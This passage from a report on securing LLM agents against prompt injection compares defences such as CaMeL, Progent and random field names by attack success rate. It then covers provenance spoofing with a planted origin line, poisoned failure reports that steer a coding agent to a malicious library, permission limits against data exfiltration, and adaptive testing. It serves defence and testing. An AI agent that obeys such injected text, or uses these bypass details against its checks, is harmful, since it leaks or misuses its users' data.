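| Prompt Guard 2 (detector) | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (compares actions with the user's request) | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT (plans first, then acts) | 40.7% |
| Random field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent (limits on tool calls) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

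CaMeL's guarantee still holds without policies, because the attacks cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong values but don't add steps to the plan. Normal policies should have stopped more of the attacks, but Choi and colleagues found a programming error that removed the tags from values the quarantined model extracted. The error, which they could find because the code was public, shows that a sound design can be implemented incorrectly. They reported it to CaMeL's developers.

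Random names work somewhat like a key. The software adds an unpredictable code to each field name, or uses one as the reference for each button on a web page. The attacker can't know the code because they wrote the false review before the code was generated. In the web page tests, attacks never succeeded without the right code but succeeded 60–100% of the time with it, so nearly all the protection came from a secret that changes each time. ChatGPT Atlas already used random references, and the attack on it failed. With random names, the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks in the AgentDojo test. Most attacks that got through added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history. The agent included the item in the total even though its field names were wrong.

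Systems that track where data came from must get their labels from a source that an attacker can't alter. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which one planted line, falsely stating where some data came from, defeated a simple check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to have the software record which tool call returned the data and ignore any claims in the text about its origin.

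An agent can't use even correct labels to determine whether a statement is true. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that chooses software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker submits false reports that a safe library fails and a malicious one works. AIOpsShield would not help, because the false information is in the counts, not in text that a visitor typed. The operator could instead check whether a single customer supplied most of the failure reports.

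### Limiting what a misled agent can do

An operator can also restrict an agent's permissions, so that an attacker who misleads it can do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The paper's central rule, which Willison quotes elsewhere, is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

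One application of this idea is to avoid giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders together. An attacker who wants to steal data through an injection needs all three. If an assistant reads strangers' email and the company's files but can't send anything out, an injection may make it write a misleading summary but can't make it forward the files. The assistant could still do other kinds of damage, such as deleting files if it had permission.

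Permissions have to be specific to be useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, can still leak data through any channel the sandbox allows, such as email. Narrow limits also block some legitimate work. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), they lowered task success on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points in a strict version and 8.6 in an interactive one. In August 2026, Willison recommended running unattended programming agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and cloud credentials out of their reach.

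The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. He recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit an agent's actions, and repeats a rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

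In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the software vendor TinyFish, the agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US agency NIST, asked in January for information on how to secure agents and measure their security.

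### Testing with the design disclosed

A defence meant to survive publication needs testers who have its code, policies and templates and are free to change their attacks as they learn. CAISI likewise concluded from its experiments that tests of agents need to adapt, because a system that handles known attacks may still fail against new ones. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had mostly looked good against fixed lists of attacks.

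The testers should concentrate on what the defence depends on. For AIOpsShield, they could look for a field that outsiders can fill in but no template covers. For CaMeL, they could check whether tags survive every step and whether outside text can reach a planning model through another agent. Sending thousands of stock injections is a slow way to find such gaps.

It also helps to give testers more power than any expected attacker. *Bounded Agents* skips the injection and assumes the attacker has taken over the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software adds the harmful call itself, and the permission system has to stop it. The result doesn't depend on how well the model resists planted text. By contrast, the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the tests couldn't show whether CaMeL helped for that model.

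If none of 949 attempts succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If none of 180 attempts succeed, the number of trials in the original attack on IT-operations agents, it could be as high as about 2%. These limits apply only to further attacks of the same kind, and an attacker who has found a log field the defence doesn't cover may succeed nearly every time.

Black-box tests are still useful for estimating what attackers can do before they learn the design. Operators should report those results separately, with the number of attempts and the feedback the testers received. If operators average them with results from testers who knew the design, secrecy will make the defence look stronger than it is. For each result, they should also report the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with the same settings.
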